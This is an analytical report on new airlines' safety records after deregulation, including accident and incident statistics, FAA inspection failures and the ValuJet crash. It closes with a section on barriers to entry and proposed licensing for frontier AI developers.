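The new airlines' overall accident rate was about two-thirds higher than the established airlines', but their heavier use of commuter aircraft explains about a third of the gap. Commuter aircraft made 86 percent of the new airlines' departures, compared with 34 percent of the established airlines', and commuter flights have more accidents. If the established airlines had flown the same mix as the new ones, their accident rate would have been about 0.44 instead of 0.36.

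Most of the rest comes from four accidents on large aircraft. The 95 percent Poisson interval for a count of four is 1.09 to 10.24. Over about 296,000 departures, that is a rate of about 0.4 to 3.5 accidents per 100,000. The new airlines' true accident rate on large aircraft could therefore have been only slightly above the established airlines' 0.30, or more than ten times as high.

The established airlines' rate is just outside the interval, so the difference is statistically significant by the usual test. With one fewer accident, the interval would be about 0.2 to 3.0, and the difference would not be significant. The evidence is weaker still because the calculation treats accidents as independent, and three airlines had all four.

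The Department of Transportation and the FAA complained that such small numbers produced "substantial negative bias" against the new airlines. GAO replied that it had counted every event, not just a sample. That reply was partly wrong, because even a complete count doesn't reveal the underlying risk, just as four coin tosses don't show whether a coin is fair. The department and the FAA were also partly wrong, because small numbers make a rate unreliable without biasing it in one direction. They make most small airlines look perfectly safe and a few look very dangerous. One new airline had an incident rate of 667 per 100,000 departures because it had one incident in 150 flights.

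GAO also found that new airlines had five of the period's 45 fatal accidents. That works out at nearly three times the established airlines' rate per departure, but the study did not separate large aircraft from commuter aircraft in this count. The 45 also include eight accidents in which the only person killed was not on the aircraft, such as an airline employee who walked into a propeller. The study period ended before the ValuJet crash of May 1996, which killed all 110 people aboard. ValuJet was in its third year, so a study that included 1996 would have added the crash to the new airlines' record.

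### Incidents and the airline's age

Incidents provide much stronger evidence, because there were 2,879 of them. The new airlines' rate was 52 percent higher than the established airlines', and still about 43 percent higher after adjusting for the mix of large and commuter aircraft. The difference was greatest for large aircraft, on which the new airlines had 34 incidents. The 95 percent interval for their rate on these aircraft is about 8 to 16 per 100,000 departures, well above the established airlines' rate of 5.1.

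Airlines don't report every incident, so differences in reporting could explain some of the gap. But that would require new airlines to have reported a larger share of their incidents than old ones did, and there is no obvious reason why they would have.

About half of the new airlines had no incidents, compared with a fifth of the established ones. The problems were therefore not universal, but many small new airlines would have had no incidents by luck because they made so few flights. A new airline made about 27,000 departures on average during the study, and many made far fewer. At the established airlines' rate, even an average new airline would have had only about 1.5 incidents.

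The incident rate also changed as the airlines grew older. The table shows incidents per 100,000 departures, with the number of incidents in parentheses.

| Year of operation | New, large aircraft | New commuters | All new |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.7 (1) | 5.6 (11) | 5.4 (12) |
| Second | 12.5 (14) | 8.4 (28) | 9.5 (42) |
| Third | 7.8 (9) | 11.6 (49) | 10.8 (58) |
| Fourth | 33.7 (5) | 7.4 (28) | 8.4 (33) |
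| Fifth | 19.2 (5) | 4.8 (26) | 5.5 (31) |
| Established | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

New airlines as a group had about the same incident rate as established airlines in their first year, about twice that rate in their second and third, and about the same rate again by their fifth. This pattern mostly reflects the commuter airlines, which did most of the flying. Their third-year peak is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the peaks for large aircraft in the fourth and fifth years rest on only five incidents each. Three of the four large-aircraft accidents also happened in those two years, in just 41,000 departures, so there is no sign that the airlines flying large aircraft had become safer by then.

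FAA officials suggested that new airlines' fleets grew faster than their ability to train staff and maintain aircraft. That would explain why the trouble started after the first year. It also means a check made only before an airline's first flight would come too early to detect the problem.

The later improvement is harder to interpret because GAO did not follow the same airlines through all five years. An airline that started in 1994 contributed data only for its first year, and one that started in 1986 only for its fifth. Airlines that failed early are missing from the figures for later years. The fall in the commuters' rate could mean that they learned from experience, that the worst-run ones closed, or that airlines founded in the late 1980s were better than those founded a few years later. Rose's earlier work on large airlines found that those with more experience had fewer incidents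 and fatal accidents, other things equal, which supports the first explanation.

Enforcement counts need more careful reading than incident counts because more inspections find more violations. Per departure, the FAA took action against new large airlines eight times as often as against old ones, but it also inspected them about three times as often. Per inspection, the new airlines faced about two and a half times as many actions. Ten of the 29 new airlines accounted for nearly three-quarters of the actions against the group.

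### The same question a few years later

Savage compared large airlines from 1991 to 1995 and counted accidents and incidents together. The new group contained 14 airlines, including ValuJet, Spirit, Reno and Kiwi. Rates are again per 100,000 departures, and the differences between the groups are statistically significant.

| Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Near collisions in the air | Pilot deviations |
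|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| Larger commuter airlines under Part 121 | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The new airlines had 50 percent more accidents and incidents but fewer pilot deviations, cases where a pilot breaks a rule or an air traffic control instruction. If inexperienced or badly trained pilots were the main problem, pilot deviations should have been more common too. Near collisions depend partly on how crowded the airspace is, and the airline involved may not be at fault.

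Savage called this a quick analysis and did not adjust for routes or aircraft. It also overlaps with GAO's study in four of its five years, so it is more a second look at the same evidence than an independent confirmation.

The estimate of 1.3 extra deaths a year from new jet airlines, which Savage set against the road deaths avoided, depends on this 50 percent figure. New airlines made 145,000 departures a year, and large airlines averaged 17.7 deaths per million departures. At that rate, the new airlines would have about 2.6 deaths a year, and half of that is 1.3. If they were instead twelve times as dangerous, as Barnett and Higgins found for the previous decade, there would be about 28 extra deaths a year, still far below Savage's estimate of the road deaths avoided.

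### Airlines that started around 2000 or later

There is less evidence on newer entrants, partly because fatal accidents have become rare. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, calculated that someone who took a random US domestic jet flight every day would fly for about 19,000 years before dying in a crash. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports Barnett's later finding that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell by a factor of almost three in a decade, and that US airlines remained among the safest.

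The two deadliest US airline crashes since 2009, near Buffalo and in Washington, both involved regional flights, not new low-fare airlines. That is mildly encouraging, but fatal accidents are so rare that a clean record proves very little. If an airline completes 500,000 flights without a fatal accident, the data rule out only a fatal accident rate above about 6 per million flights. US airlines averaged 0.12 per million in 2007–11, so a new airline with that record could still be fifty times as dangerous as the average.

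Federal reviews in this period mostly examined the FAA's inspections. GAO reported in 2005 that the FAA had not fully carried out its inspection program for "non-legacy" airlines, a category that mixes young airlines with older ones. In 2019 the Transportation Department's inspector general criticized the FAA's oversight of maintenance at Allegiant, a low-fare airline that had grown quickly with old MD-80 jets. That audit isn't evidence about new airlines in general, because it covered only one airline, which by GAO's 1996 definition had stopped being new more than a decade earlier.

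### What would settle the question

There is good evidence that young airlines had more frequent incidents than established ones in the early 1990s, especially in their second and third years. The evidence that they also had more fatal accidents is weaker, although data from both the 1980s and the 1990s suggest it. None of the studies supports a precise ratio, and the twelvefold figure should not be applied to new airlines in general.

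More years of fatal accident data would not help much. If new airlines were twice as dangerous as established ones, they would have to make roughly the number of flights shown in the table for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| Event counted | Rate at established airlines | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 5.1 per 100,000 | 220,000 |
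| All accidents | 0.30 per 100,000 | 3.8 million |
| Fatal accidents | 0.12 per million | 95 million |

The fatal accident rate in the table is the average for all large airlines in 2007–11. At their pace, Savage's new airlines would take more than 600 years to make 95 million flights. Counting incidents could give an answer in under two years, but incidents are useful only if airlines report them consistently and they predict serious accidents.

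A better study would follow each airline from its first flight for ten years or until it closed, so that failed airlines stayed in the data. It would compare similar aircraft on similar routes and separate new companies from old ones that had changed their business. It would also record how fast each airline grew, since the effects of age and growth are hard to tell apart in the existing studies.

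Some of the data needed to compare airlines' safety became easier to get in the 1990s. GAO had been studying how to measure individual airlines' safety since 1988. In early 1997 the NTSB adopted a new system for classifying accidents, as GAO had wanted. GAO reported that by that April the FAA had put accident, incident and traffic databases online, which made it possible to calculate comparative rates. But GAO later found that the FAA had not developed safety measures for individual airlines that the public could use.

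Flight recorders would provide far more information, because they can show that a crew landed too fast or descended too steeply even when the flight ended safely. The FAA was encouraging airlines to analyze these recordings and share the results voluntarily. Its officials worried that airlines would stop sharing if the government published safety data that identified them. GAO thought that if airlines refused to share the data, the FAA could change the rules or ask Congress for the power to require it.

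## How safety margins can wear thin, and whether inspectors noticed

Because fatal accidents are rare, an airline can spend years deferring repairs or promoting pilots too early and still have a perfect accident record.

An airline's safety margin is the distance between how it operates and the point at which accidents become likely. Nobody can observe the margin directly, so researchers look at conditions that might reduce it, such as a shortage of money, inexperience, rapid growth and reliance on outside contractors. FAA inspectors are supposed to find the resulting problems before they cause an accident.

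### When money runs short

Training and maintenance are tempting to cut because they cost money now and prevent accidents that might be years away. Passengers rarely find out about such cuts. Moses and Savage cite research that found passengers do not stay away for long even after a crash, and that the temporary loss of bookings was about 15 percent of one month's revenue.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents. The study covered 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, and used the previous year's figure because an accident can itself reduce profits. In simplified form, the model was:

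expected accidents = departures × exp(*a* + *b* × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the calendar year. The estimate of *b* was −0.97, so an operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 5 percent fewer accidents. The standard error was 0.54, which makes the result significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

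The effect was larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. Some managers may be good at both making money and running a safe airline, but that alone would not explain why an airline's accident rate tends to rise after its own bad financial years.

The effect seemed to depend on airline size. Among airlines with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, a margin five points higher went with 10 to 13 percent fewer accidents, while the six largest airlines showed no clear effect. There were too few accidents to confirm this difference, but it was clearer in incidents from 1981 to 1986. A margin one point higher went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at midsize ones. The largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. The small airlines included Midway, New York Air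 and Air Florida, but no commuter airlines.

Savage was not fully convinced. About three-quarters of the accident data came from before deregulation, and richer airlines may have had fewer accidents in the 1960s and 1970s because they could buy safer jets sooner. That objection does not apply to the incident results, which all come from the 1980s. But accident rates did not rise in the early 1980s, even though several well-known airlines were close to collapse. Savage suggests that the country may have been lucky. Another possibility is that a struggling airline can rely for a while on the crews it trained and the aircraft it maintained in better years, so the effect of cuts appears late or not at all.

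Even if Rose's estimate is right, the effect is modest. In the mid-1990s, airlines that had recently been in bankruptcy made about 960,000 flights a year. Savage assumed their accident rate was about 15 percent higher than normal. The estimate of 2.5 extra deaths a year, used in the comparison with road deaths, comes from that assumption.

### Owners with little left to lose

Some economists have argued that the danger is greatest just before bankruptcy, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a crash bankrupts the company, its creditors and the victims bear the rest of the cost.

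A hypothetical airline can save $2 million by skipping some maintenance, but this raises its chance of a crash that year by three percentage points. A crash would cost $100 million more than its insurance covers, so the added risk has an expected cost of $3 million, which is more than the saving. But if the company is worth only $10 million, its owners can't lose more than that. The added risk then costs them an average of $300,000, and they come out ahead by skipping the work.

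Moses and Savage reply that another airline usually buys a failing one, and that a crash lowers the sale price. If a buyer would pay $80 million for the airline in the example, the owners' expected loss rises to $2.4 million and the maintenance is once again worth doing. The original argument therefore applies mainly to airlines with little left to sell. It also leaves out the pilots, who would be on the aircraft, and the managers, who would have trouble finding another job after a crash.

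In a 1986 survey of members of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, half thought deregulation had greatly affected safety, and nearly 70 percent put some of the blame on financial pressure. Airlines have a list of equipment that may be out of order without grounding the aircraft. Ten percent of the pilots said they were frequently pressed to fly when the list did not allow it, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. About half thought their aircraft had too many deferred repairs.

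Many of the union's members had lost pay or job security because of deregulation and had good reason to dislike it, so the overall percentages are weak evidence. A comparison among the pilots is more useful. Savage and Moses found that pilots at airlines that had lost money between 1980 and 1985 were more likely to say that their initial training was inadequate and that maintenance had declined. A general grievance against deregulation would not explain that difference, but pay cuts at the loss-making airlines might explain some of it by making their pilots more dissatisfied in general.

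### Inexperience and the Air Florida crash

Rose also tested whether airlines become safer with experience, measured as the total miles flown in scheduled interstate service since 1954. In one version of the model, each additional billion miles was associated with about 22 percent fewer fatal accidents. The effect on accidents of all kinds was too small to distinguish from zero.

A new airline with 50 jets, each flying a million miles a year, would take twenty years to fly a billion miles. After three years, the same formula would predict a reduction in fatal accidents of only about 4 percent. The estimate therefore mostly reflects differences among large, long-established airlines and is a poor guide to how much a new one learns in its first few years.

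Moses and Savage note that economic theory does not clearly predict that new airlines will be less safe. A company without a reputation might spend more on safety to build one. But even an airline committed to safety needed experienced crews, and the hiring boom after 1978 made them harder to find. The Flight Safety Foundation, an international organization with no stake in the debate over deregulation, reported that pilots had considerably less experience on average than before, especially at commuter airlines and the smaller jet airlines.

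The best-known case is the crash of an Air Florida Boeing 737 on 13 January 1982. The plane took off from Washington in a snowstorm with ice on its wings. The crew had not switched on the system that keeps ice out of the engines, and blocked sensors made the engines appear to be producing more thrust than they were. The plane barely climbed, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. Seventy-eight people died, including four on the bridge. Investigators listed the crew's limited experience of flying jets in winter among the contributing factors.

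According to Moses and Savage, the official findings also partly blamed weak FAA supervision of how Air Florida qualified its pilots. The airline had been expanding beyond its home state for only about three years, so the crash fits the idea that an airline can outgrow its crews' experience. But crews at older airlines have made similar mistakes with ice, and one accident cannot show how much Air Florida's growth contributed.

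### Growth and outside contractors

Growth can reduce the safety margin even when an airline has plenty of money. An airline that doubles its fleet in a year needs roughly twice as many pilots, mechanics and dispatchers. About half of them will have worked there for less than a year, and many of their supervisors will also be new to their jobs.

Contracting out maintenance lets an airline grow without building hangars or hiring hundreds of mechanics. It can be safe, since a specialist repair shop may know an aircraft type better than a small airline does. Federal rules still make the airline responsible for the work, but its managers have to supervise people they did not hire or train, sometimes in several cities.

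Contracting also makes the FAA's job harder. *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the NTSB's official report on the ValuJet crash, records testimony from the manager of the FAA's Atlanta office that inspectors at a traditional airline could walk across the street to check its training and maintenance. ValuJet's contractors were all over the country.

### Fewer inspectors and more airlines

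The FAA had more work certifying and inspecting airlines after 1978. Besides certifying the new jet airlines, it had to recertify about 4,000 operators of small aircraft under stricter rules it had introduced that year. Yet GAO found that the FAA cut its inspector posts from 1,748 in 1981 to 1,494 in 1983 to meet budget targets. The FAA's head planned to cut another 77, but the Secretary of Transportation reversed the policy in February 1984.

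J. E. O'Brien, who presented the pilots' case at a 1987 conference, calculated that the number of inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. GAO's figures do not give the same ratios. The size of the decline depends on which inspectors and airlines are counted, as the table shows.

| Measure | 1978 | 1985 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors per airline (O'Brien) | 4 | 1.5 | −63% |
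| Airline inspector posts per airline flying large aircraft | 10.1 | 4.6 | −55% |
| All inspector posts per scheduled airline | 6.3 | 5.0 | −22% |
| All inspector posts per 100 scheduled aircraft | 43 | 36 | −17% |

The last three rows use authorized posts, some of which were vacant. The decline per aircraft was much smaller than the decline per airline because many of the new airlines were small. But even an airline with five aircraft needs its own manuals, training program and management, and inspectors have to check all of them. The actual loss of oversight was probably between the extremes in the table.

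Inspectors also spent little time inspecting. The FAA's guidelines had ranked inspection above certification since 1977, but local managers generally put certification first. Records from five district offices for 1985 show that inspectors spent about 80 percent of their time on certification and other tasks. Companies waiting for a certificate or for permission to fly a new route put pressure on the FAA, but airlines had no reason to press for inspections. According to Savage, the FAA later admitted that routine checks had been "mostly left undone."

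GAO looked at 92 airlines and 28 kinds of inspection that the FAA considered critical. In fiscal 1984, none of the airlines received all 28, and more than half had no inspection of aircraft electronics at their main base.

In the spring of 1984 the FAA assessed 327 airlines in a special check of the whole industry. It examined 43 of them closely and found 1,361 problems at those 43. An expert task force concluded that adequate routine inspections should have caught 68 percent of these problems. The FAA grounded or restricted 11 airlines, and five others withdrew pilots or stopped flying voluntarily.

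The inspectors also noticed that airlines with safety problems often contracted out much of their maintenance or training, had weak internal audits, had recently expanded or changed aircraft, or were in financial trouble. Some had managers whose attitudes did not suit a safe airline. In 1987 GAO recommended that the FAA use these warning signs to decide which airlines to inspect more often, because the FAA's new standards required about the same minimum level of inspection for every airline.

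By then the FAA was hiring again. It planned to have 1,975 inspector posts in 1987, more than ever before. But it needed over 700 new people to fill them, and they would take two to four years to become fully effective.

### Provincetown-Boston Airlines

GAO's account of Provincetown-Boston Airlines shows how an airline could pass inspections while breaking the rules. The airline, which flew small aircraft in New England and Florida, doubled in size between 1981 and 1984 and became the country's largest regional airline, with as many as eight types of aircraft. The FAA did not have enough staff to test the growing number of pilots, so it let the airline test its own.

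From 1978 to 1983, five inspections found problems with the airline's load records, five with its pilot records and four with its training. In August 1983 a former pilot told the FAA that the airline was falsifying flight records, letting pilots exceed their hours and flying unsafe aircraft. Two special inspections early in 1984 found nothing significant. Inspectors were mostly checking paperwork and had no training in detecting fraud.

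The FAA confirmed the allegations only after it took sworn statements from current and former employees in October 1984. It revoked the airline's certificate on 10 November, 15 months after the pilot's complaint. It then assigned up to 14 inspectors to help the airline qualify again, and the first small aircraft were back in service about two weeks later.

The airline had three fatal accidents that year, two before the revocation and one shortly after it resumed flying. Investigators attributed one to pilot error, one to the wrong fuel and the third, in a preliminary finding, to a faulty tail. The FAA found no rule violations by the airline in any of the three. The case is therefore good evidence that inspectors could miss serious misconduct, but not that the misconduct caused the crashes. GAO chose the airline because the FAA had already identified it as a problem, so its record does not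 represent regional airlines in general.

### ValuJet

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta on 26 October 1993 with two DC-9s and eight flights a day. It grew to ten aircraft and 70 daily flights by March 1994, 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights by December 1994, and 52 aircraft by May 1996.

In June 1994 the airline hired a new head of operations, who later told NTSB investigators that the company had kept poor maintenance records and that growing so fast had made it careless. Early in 1995 the head of operations and the company's president agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year, but the fleet grew by 26 that year.

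ValuJet did routine checks itself but sent its aircraft elsewhere for heavy maintenance. It used 21 outside facilities, three of which handled the biggest jobs. One of these, SabreTech in Miami, relied heavily on temporary workers. Of the 587 people who worked on three aircraft ValuJet had just bought, a quarter were SabreTech's own employees. About two-thirds of those employees held a mechanic's license, compared with just over a third of the temporary workers. The rules required a license only for those directly in charge of the work.

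#### What the FAA knew

The FAA did notice that ValuJet was in trouble. Its inspectors made 1,471 maintenance-related checks of the airline between its certification and the crash. A regional team reported nine problems in 1994, and a national team reported 58 in 1995. The airline also had a series of visible failures:

- In May 1995 a plane landed in Atlanta with one fuel tank empty.
- In June 1995 an engine broke apart.
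- In January 1996 a crew with a landing-gear problem continued to Nashville instead of returning to Atlanta, and had an accident on landing.
- In January and February 1996 two planes ran off runways.

On 14 February 1996 a maintenance division at FAA headquarters completed a summary of ValuJet's record. It listed 46 violations since 1993, of which 20 were still open. The division also criticized the FAA's own work, noting that inspectors had not checked the airline's structural inspection program in the previous two years. Its first recommendation was to consider making the airline go through certification again immediately.

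Neither ValuJet nor the FAA's Atlanta office, which supervised the airline, saw this document before the crash, although a headquarters employee passed on some of the concerns in it. The division's manager testified to personally delivering a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who denied knowing about it.

The manager of the Atlanta office had asked for more inspectors, but headquarters refused because the office had enough under its staffing formula, which ignored an airline's growth. From August 1995 ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the inspector in charge of its flight operations had one assistant to help test them. The inspector told the investigators, "I had no right to step in and request that they be slowed."

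The office began a 120-day special inspection on 22 February 1996, and a week later it wrote to ValuJet that the company lacked a structure to handle its growth. It moved the lists of ValuJet's aircraft and airports into the airline's operations specifications, so that ValuJet would need FAA approval to add to them. In the first week of the inspection, maintenance delays rose to three times their January average. Deferred repairs rose from 12 a day to 58. The aircraft are unlikely to have suddenly got worse, so mechanics were probably recording faults they had previously overlooked.

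By 1 May, inspectors had made 306 more checks but had not visited any of the heavy maintenance contractors. The FAA's main maintenance inspector for ValuJet had tried to inspect SabreTech in January but was called away to another problem after a few hours. SabreTech had its own FAA inspector, who was also responsible for 20 other repair stations and ten aircraft operators.

#### Flight 592

ValuJet had told SabreTech to replace the oxygen generators on two of the newly bought aircraft because most had passed their 12-year limit. These steel canisters, about nine inches long, supply oxygen to the passengers' emergency masks. When someone pulls a mask down, a cord removes a pin and a spring strikes a small explosive cap, which starts a chemical reaction that produces oxygen and heats the canister to as much as 500°F.

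A generator that has expired but never fired can still go off. In its instructions, ValuJet warned the mechanics about the heat and told them to put a safety cap on any unused generator, but it left out the last step in the manufacturer's manual, which covered storage and disposal. The manual required firing a generator and letting it cool before disposing of it.

SabreTech sent the old generators back to ValuJet without safety caps or hazard labels. The shipping ticket described the five boxes as empty oxygen canisters. Workers at Miami airport loaded the boxes and three aircraft tires into the front cargo hold of flight 592, which left for Atlanta on 11 May 1996. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher because class D holds like this one were supposed to smother a fire by limiting its air supply, which does not work when the cargo produces oxygen.

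About six minutes after takeoff the crew heard an unexplained sound and began losing electrical systems. Within half a minute people in the cabin were shouting that there was a fire. The pilots turned back toward Miami, but the plane crashed in the Everglades less than four minutes after the sound. All 105 passengers and five crew members died.

NTSB identified three probable causes:

- SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the unused generators properly.
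- ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance.
- The FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in class D cargo holds.

The NTSB also criticized the FAA for weak monitoring of ValuJet's heavy maintenance and of SabreTech, and for not responding adequately to earlier fires involving oxygen generators. ValuJet had a policy against carrying hazardous materials, but it had not made sure that its own and its contractors' workers knew about it. SabreTech did not train its employees to recognize or ship such materials.

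The FAA's separate program for checking hazardous cargo made 7,593 inspections in 1993 and 3,073 in 1995, a fall of about 60 percent. An official attributed the fall to staff cuts and the growing demands of airport security.

#### The grounding and AirTran

ValuJet stopped flying on 18 June under an agreement with the FAA and paid $2 million toward the cost of the investigation. By then the special inspection had produced 584 findings. The FAA returned the airline's certificate in August, after ValuJet retrained its pilots and mechanics, reduced its number of contractors and settled on one version of the DC-9 instead of eleven.

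ValuJet resumed service on 30 September with permission to fly up to nine aircraft at first and add six more soon afterward. In July 1997 it announced the merger that gave it the name AirTran. The airline survived a crash and a grounding of more than three months, but the change of name suggests that its owners thought passengers still remembered them.

### What the FAA changed

On the day ValuJet stopped flying, the FAA announced a 90-day review of its own inspection system. The reviewers found that the Department of Transportation did not ask applicants seeking to start an airline whether they planned to contract out their maintenance. They also found that the inspectors responsible for an airline did not always hear about problems other inspectors had discovered at the repair stations it used, and that the FAA's database had no code linking repair stations to their airline customers.

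The review recommended checking more closely whether new airlines had the resources to grow. The FAA also began requiring airlines to audit any company they planned to use for major maintenance and to get an inspector's approval before using it. The inspector had to visit the contractor too, but FAA officials told the NTSB that one visit was enough. Later the FAA told its inspectors to check each year how airlines were auditing their contractors.

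Critics thought the FAA's duty to promote aviation had made it too friendly to airlines, and Congress removed that duty. But the underlying problems were old. Savage notes that in 1996 GAO listed 31 of its reports since 1985 that criticized the FAA's inspection programs, and that GAO said serious weaknesses had gone unresolved for nearly a decade.

In 1998 the FAA introduced a system meant to direct inspectors to the greatest risks at each airline instead of giving them a fixed list of checks. It started with the ten largest airlines. This made sense for covering the most passengers, but Rose's results and the ValuJet case both suggested that smaller airlines needed the attention more. Criticisms by GAO in 2005 and the inspector general in 2019 suggest that the FAA was still having trouble overseeing the smaller and faster-growing part of the industry.

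Better targeting of inspections would not have been enough to prevent the ValuJet crash in 1996. The FAA already had a computer system that compared airlines' safety data and warned of possible trouble, and ValuJet's results were bad enough to trigger a warning in most of the months that headquarters studied. Inspectors knew that the airline was growing too fast and depended heavily on contractors. But the strongest recommendation never reached the office that could have acted on it, and inspectors did not visit SabreTech, the contractor where the fatal mistake occurred. Requiring ValuJet to requalify in February might have slowed the airline down, but it would have prevented the crash only if it had led ValuJet or FAA staff to look closely at SabreTech or had stopped ValuJet from flying.

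### How typical was ValuJet?

ValuJet had most of the warning signs that the FAA had identified in 1984. At the time of the crash it was also in its third year, and GAO found in a 1996 study that new airlines' incident rates were near their peak at that age. In those respects the crash looks like an extreme example of a common problem.

Few airlines grew as fast as ValuJet, which went from two aircraft to 52 in under three years. People Express came closest, with more than seventy aircraft after less than five years, and it never had a fatal accident. Many other new airlines stayed small, and some had no recorded incidents. ValuJet's record became unusually well known because one of its aircraft crashed, so other new airlines may have had similar problems that nobody investigated as thoroughly.

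The accident's causes were only partly specific to a new airline. SabreTech could have sent mislabeled generators to any customer, and older airlines also flew aircraft with class D holds. An established airline with its own maintenance base and experienced cargo staff might have been more likely to catch the mistake, but this is hard to prove. ValuJet is strong evidence that an airline can grow faster than its managers and the FAA can supervise it, but much weaker evidence about how often new airlines do so, or how many of those that do will have a fatal accident.

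## What limits entry into AI development now, and the rules proposed

No US agency has ever decided how many companies may train AI models or what they may charge, as the CAB did for airlines. Nor does any agency certify a developer before it starts, as the FAA certifies an airline. The current debate is mostly about whether developers should need something like the airlines' safety certificate.

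The federal government examines some models before release, but developers take part voluntarily. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release. He had put off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order expressly authorizes no mandatory license or preclearance (Mondaq, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*). Under the order, the National Security Agency will run classified tests (Ropes & Gray 2026, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already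 had voluntary testing agreements with the major developers (Davis Wright Tremaine 2026).

That same month the government acted much more like a gatekeeper. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. A similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These decisions held back established companies rather than new ones, but they show that a developer can need the government's approval in practice even when no law sets out the requirements for getting it. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

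### What a newcomer has to pay for

The largest barrier is computing power. Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps it takes. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs.

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a rented chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁷ operations then needs about 700 million chip-hours and costs about $1.4 billion. Even with 100,000 chips, it would take more than nine months. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the final run could cost much less, but the estimate leaves out failed experiments, salaries, data and the computing power needed to serve customers. Avelo, by comparison, started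 an airline in 2021 with $125 million.

Like aircraft, chips can be handed back and used by someone else if a company gives up. But if a model disappoints, the developer can't redeploy the money spent on training it the way an airline moves a plane to a better route. The developer also has little time to earn that money back, since American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart," according to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

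Skilled staff are scarce too, and the biggest companies can outbid a newcomer for them. Chip export controls are the one barrier here that the US government created deliberately. They restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Like the citizenship rule for airlines, they depend on where a company is from, not how competent it is.

Access to the leading AI models may be a newer barrier to entry, because these models now help to build their successors. EconoTimes has reported that Anthropic limits the use of Fable 5 for frontier AI development. If such models become important research tools, a newcomer without full access to them will work more slowly than the company that owns them. American and United had a comparable advantage when they owned the reservation systems through which new airlines had to sell tickets.

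### What makes entry easier

A new developer doesn't have to build a data center, because cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour. It doesn't have to train a model from scratch either. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and train the model further. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two of Sacks's examples, the startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which both used their own data to further train Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model.

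Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. This can cost far less than developing the same abilities through a full training run. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models, but the ban is hard to enforce.

These shortcuts make it much easier to start selling AI products than to reach the frontier. Lovable, whose product builds software from written instructions, raised $400 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $13.3 billion without needing to train a frontier model. A company that starts from another developer's weights depends on that developer to keep publishing new ones. Amodei has argued that open models only partly solve the problem of concentration, because running them still takes a lot of computing power.

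### How many developers there are

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Nvidia mainly sells chips, which leaves about five American companies at or near the frontier. Adding Microsoft, Amazon and the strongest Chinese developers brings the total to around ten.

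Market shares are even harder to measure. In June, Axios found Chinese models in several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and may care more about price than most customers do. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, that use may not appear in any developer's revenue.

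The AI market has few companies, but it hasn't settled so far, and their positions can change very quickly. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Jeremy Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The airline People Express took two years to quadruple its revenue. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, described the AI industry to Axios as one of "constant leapfrogging" between developers.

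Some AI developers have already exited the market. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a startup that trained its own large models, and paid to license its technology. Google made a similar deal that year with Character.AI, which lets users talk to AI characters, and hired its founders. Both large companies gained the smaller ones' most valuable people without formally buying the businesses.

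Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The case is weak evidence of what it costs to compete at the frontier, because Character.AI was a consumer service whose founders had left and which faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it.

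### Laws that attach duties to size

Several governments have passed laws for large AI developers. None of them lets an official refuse a company permission to start.

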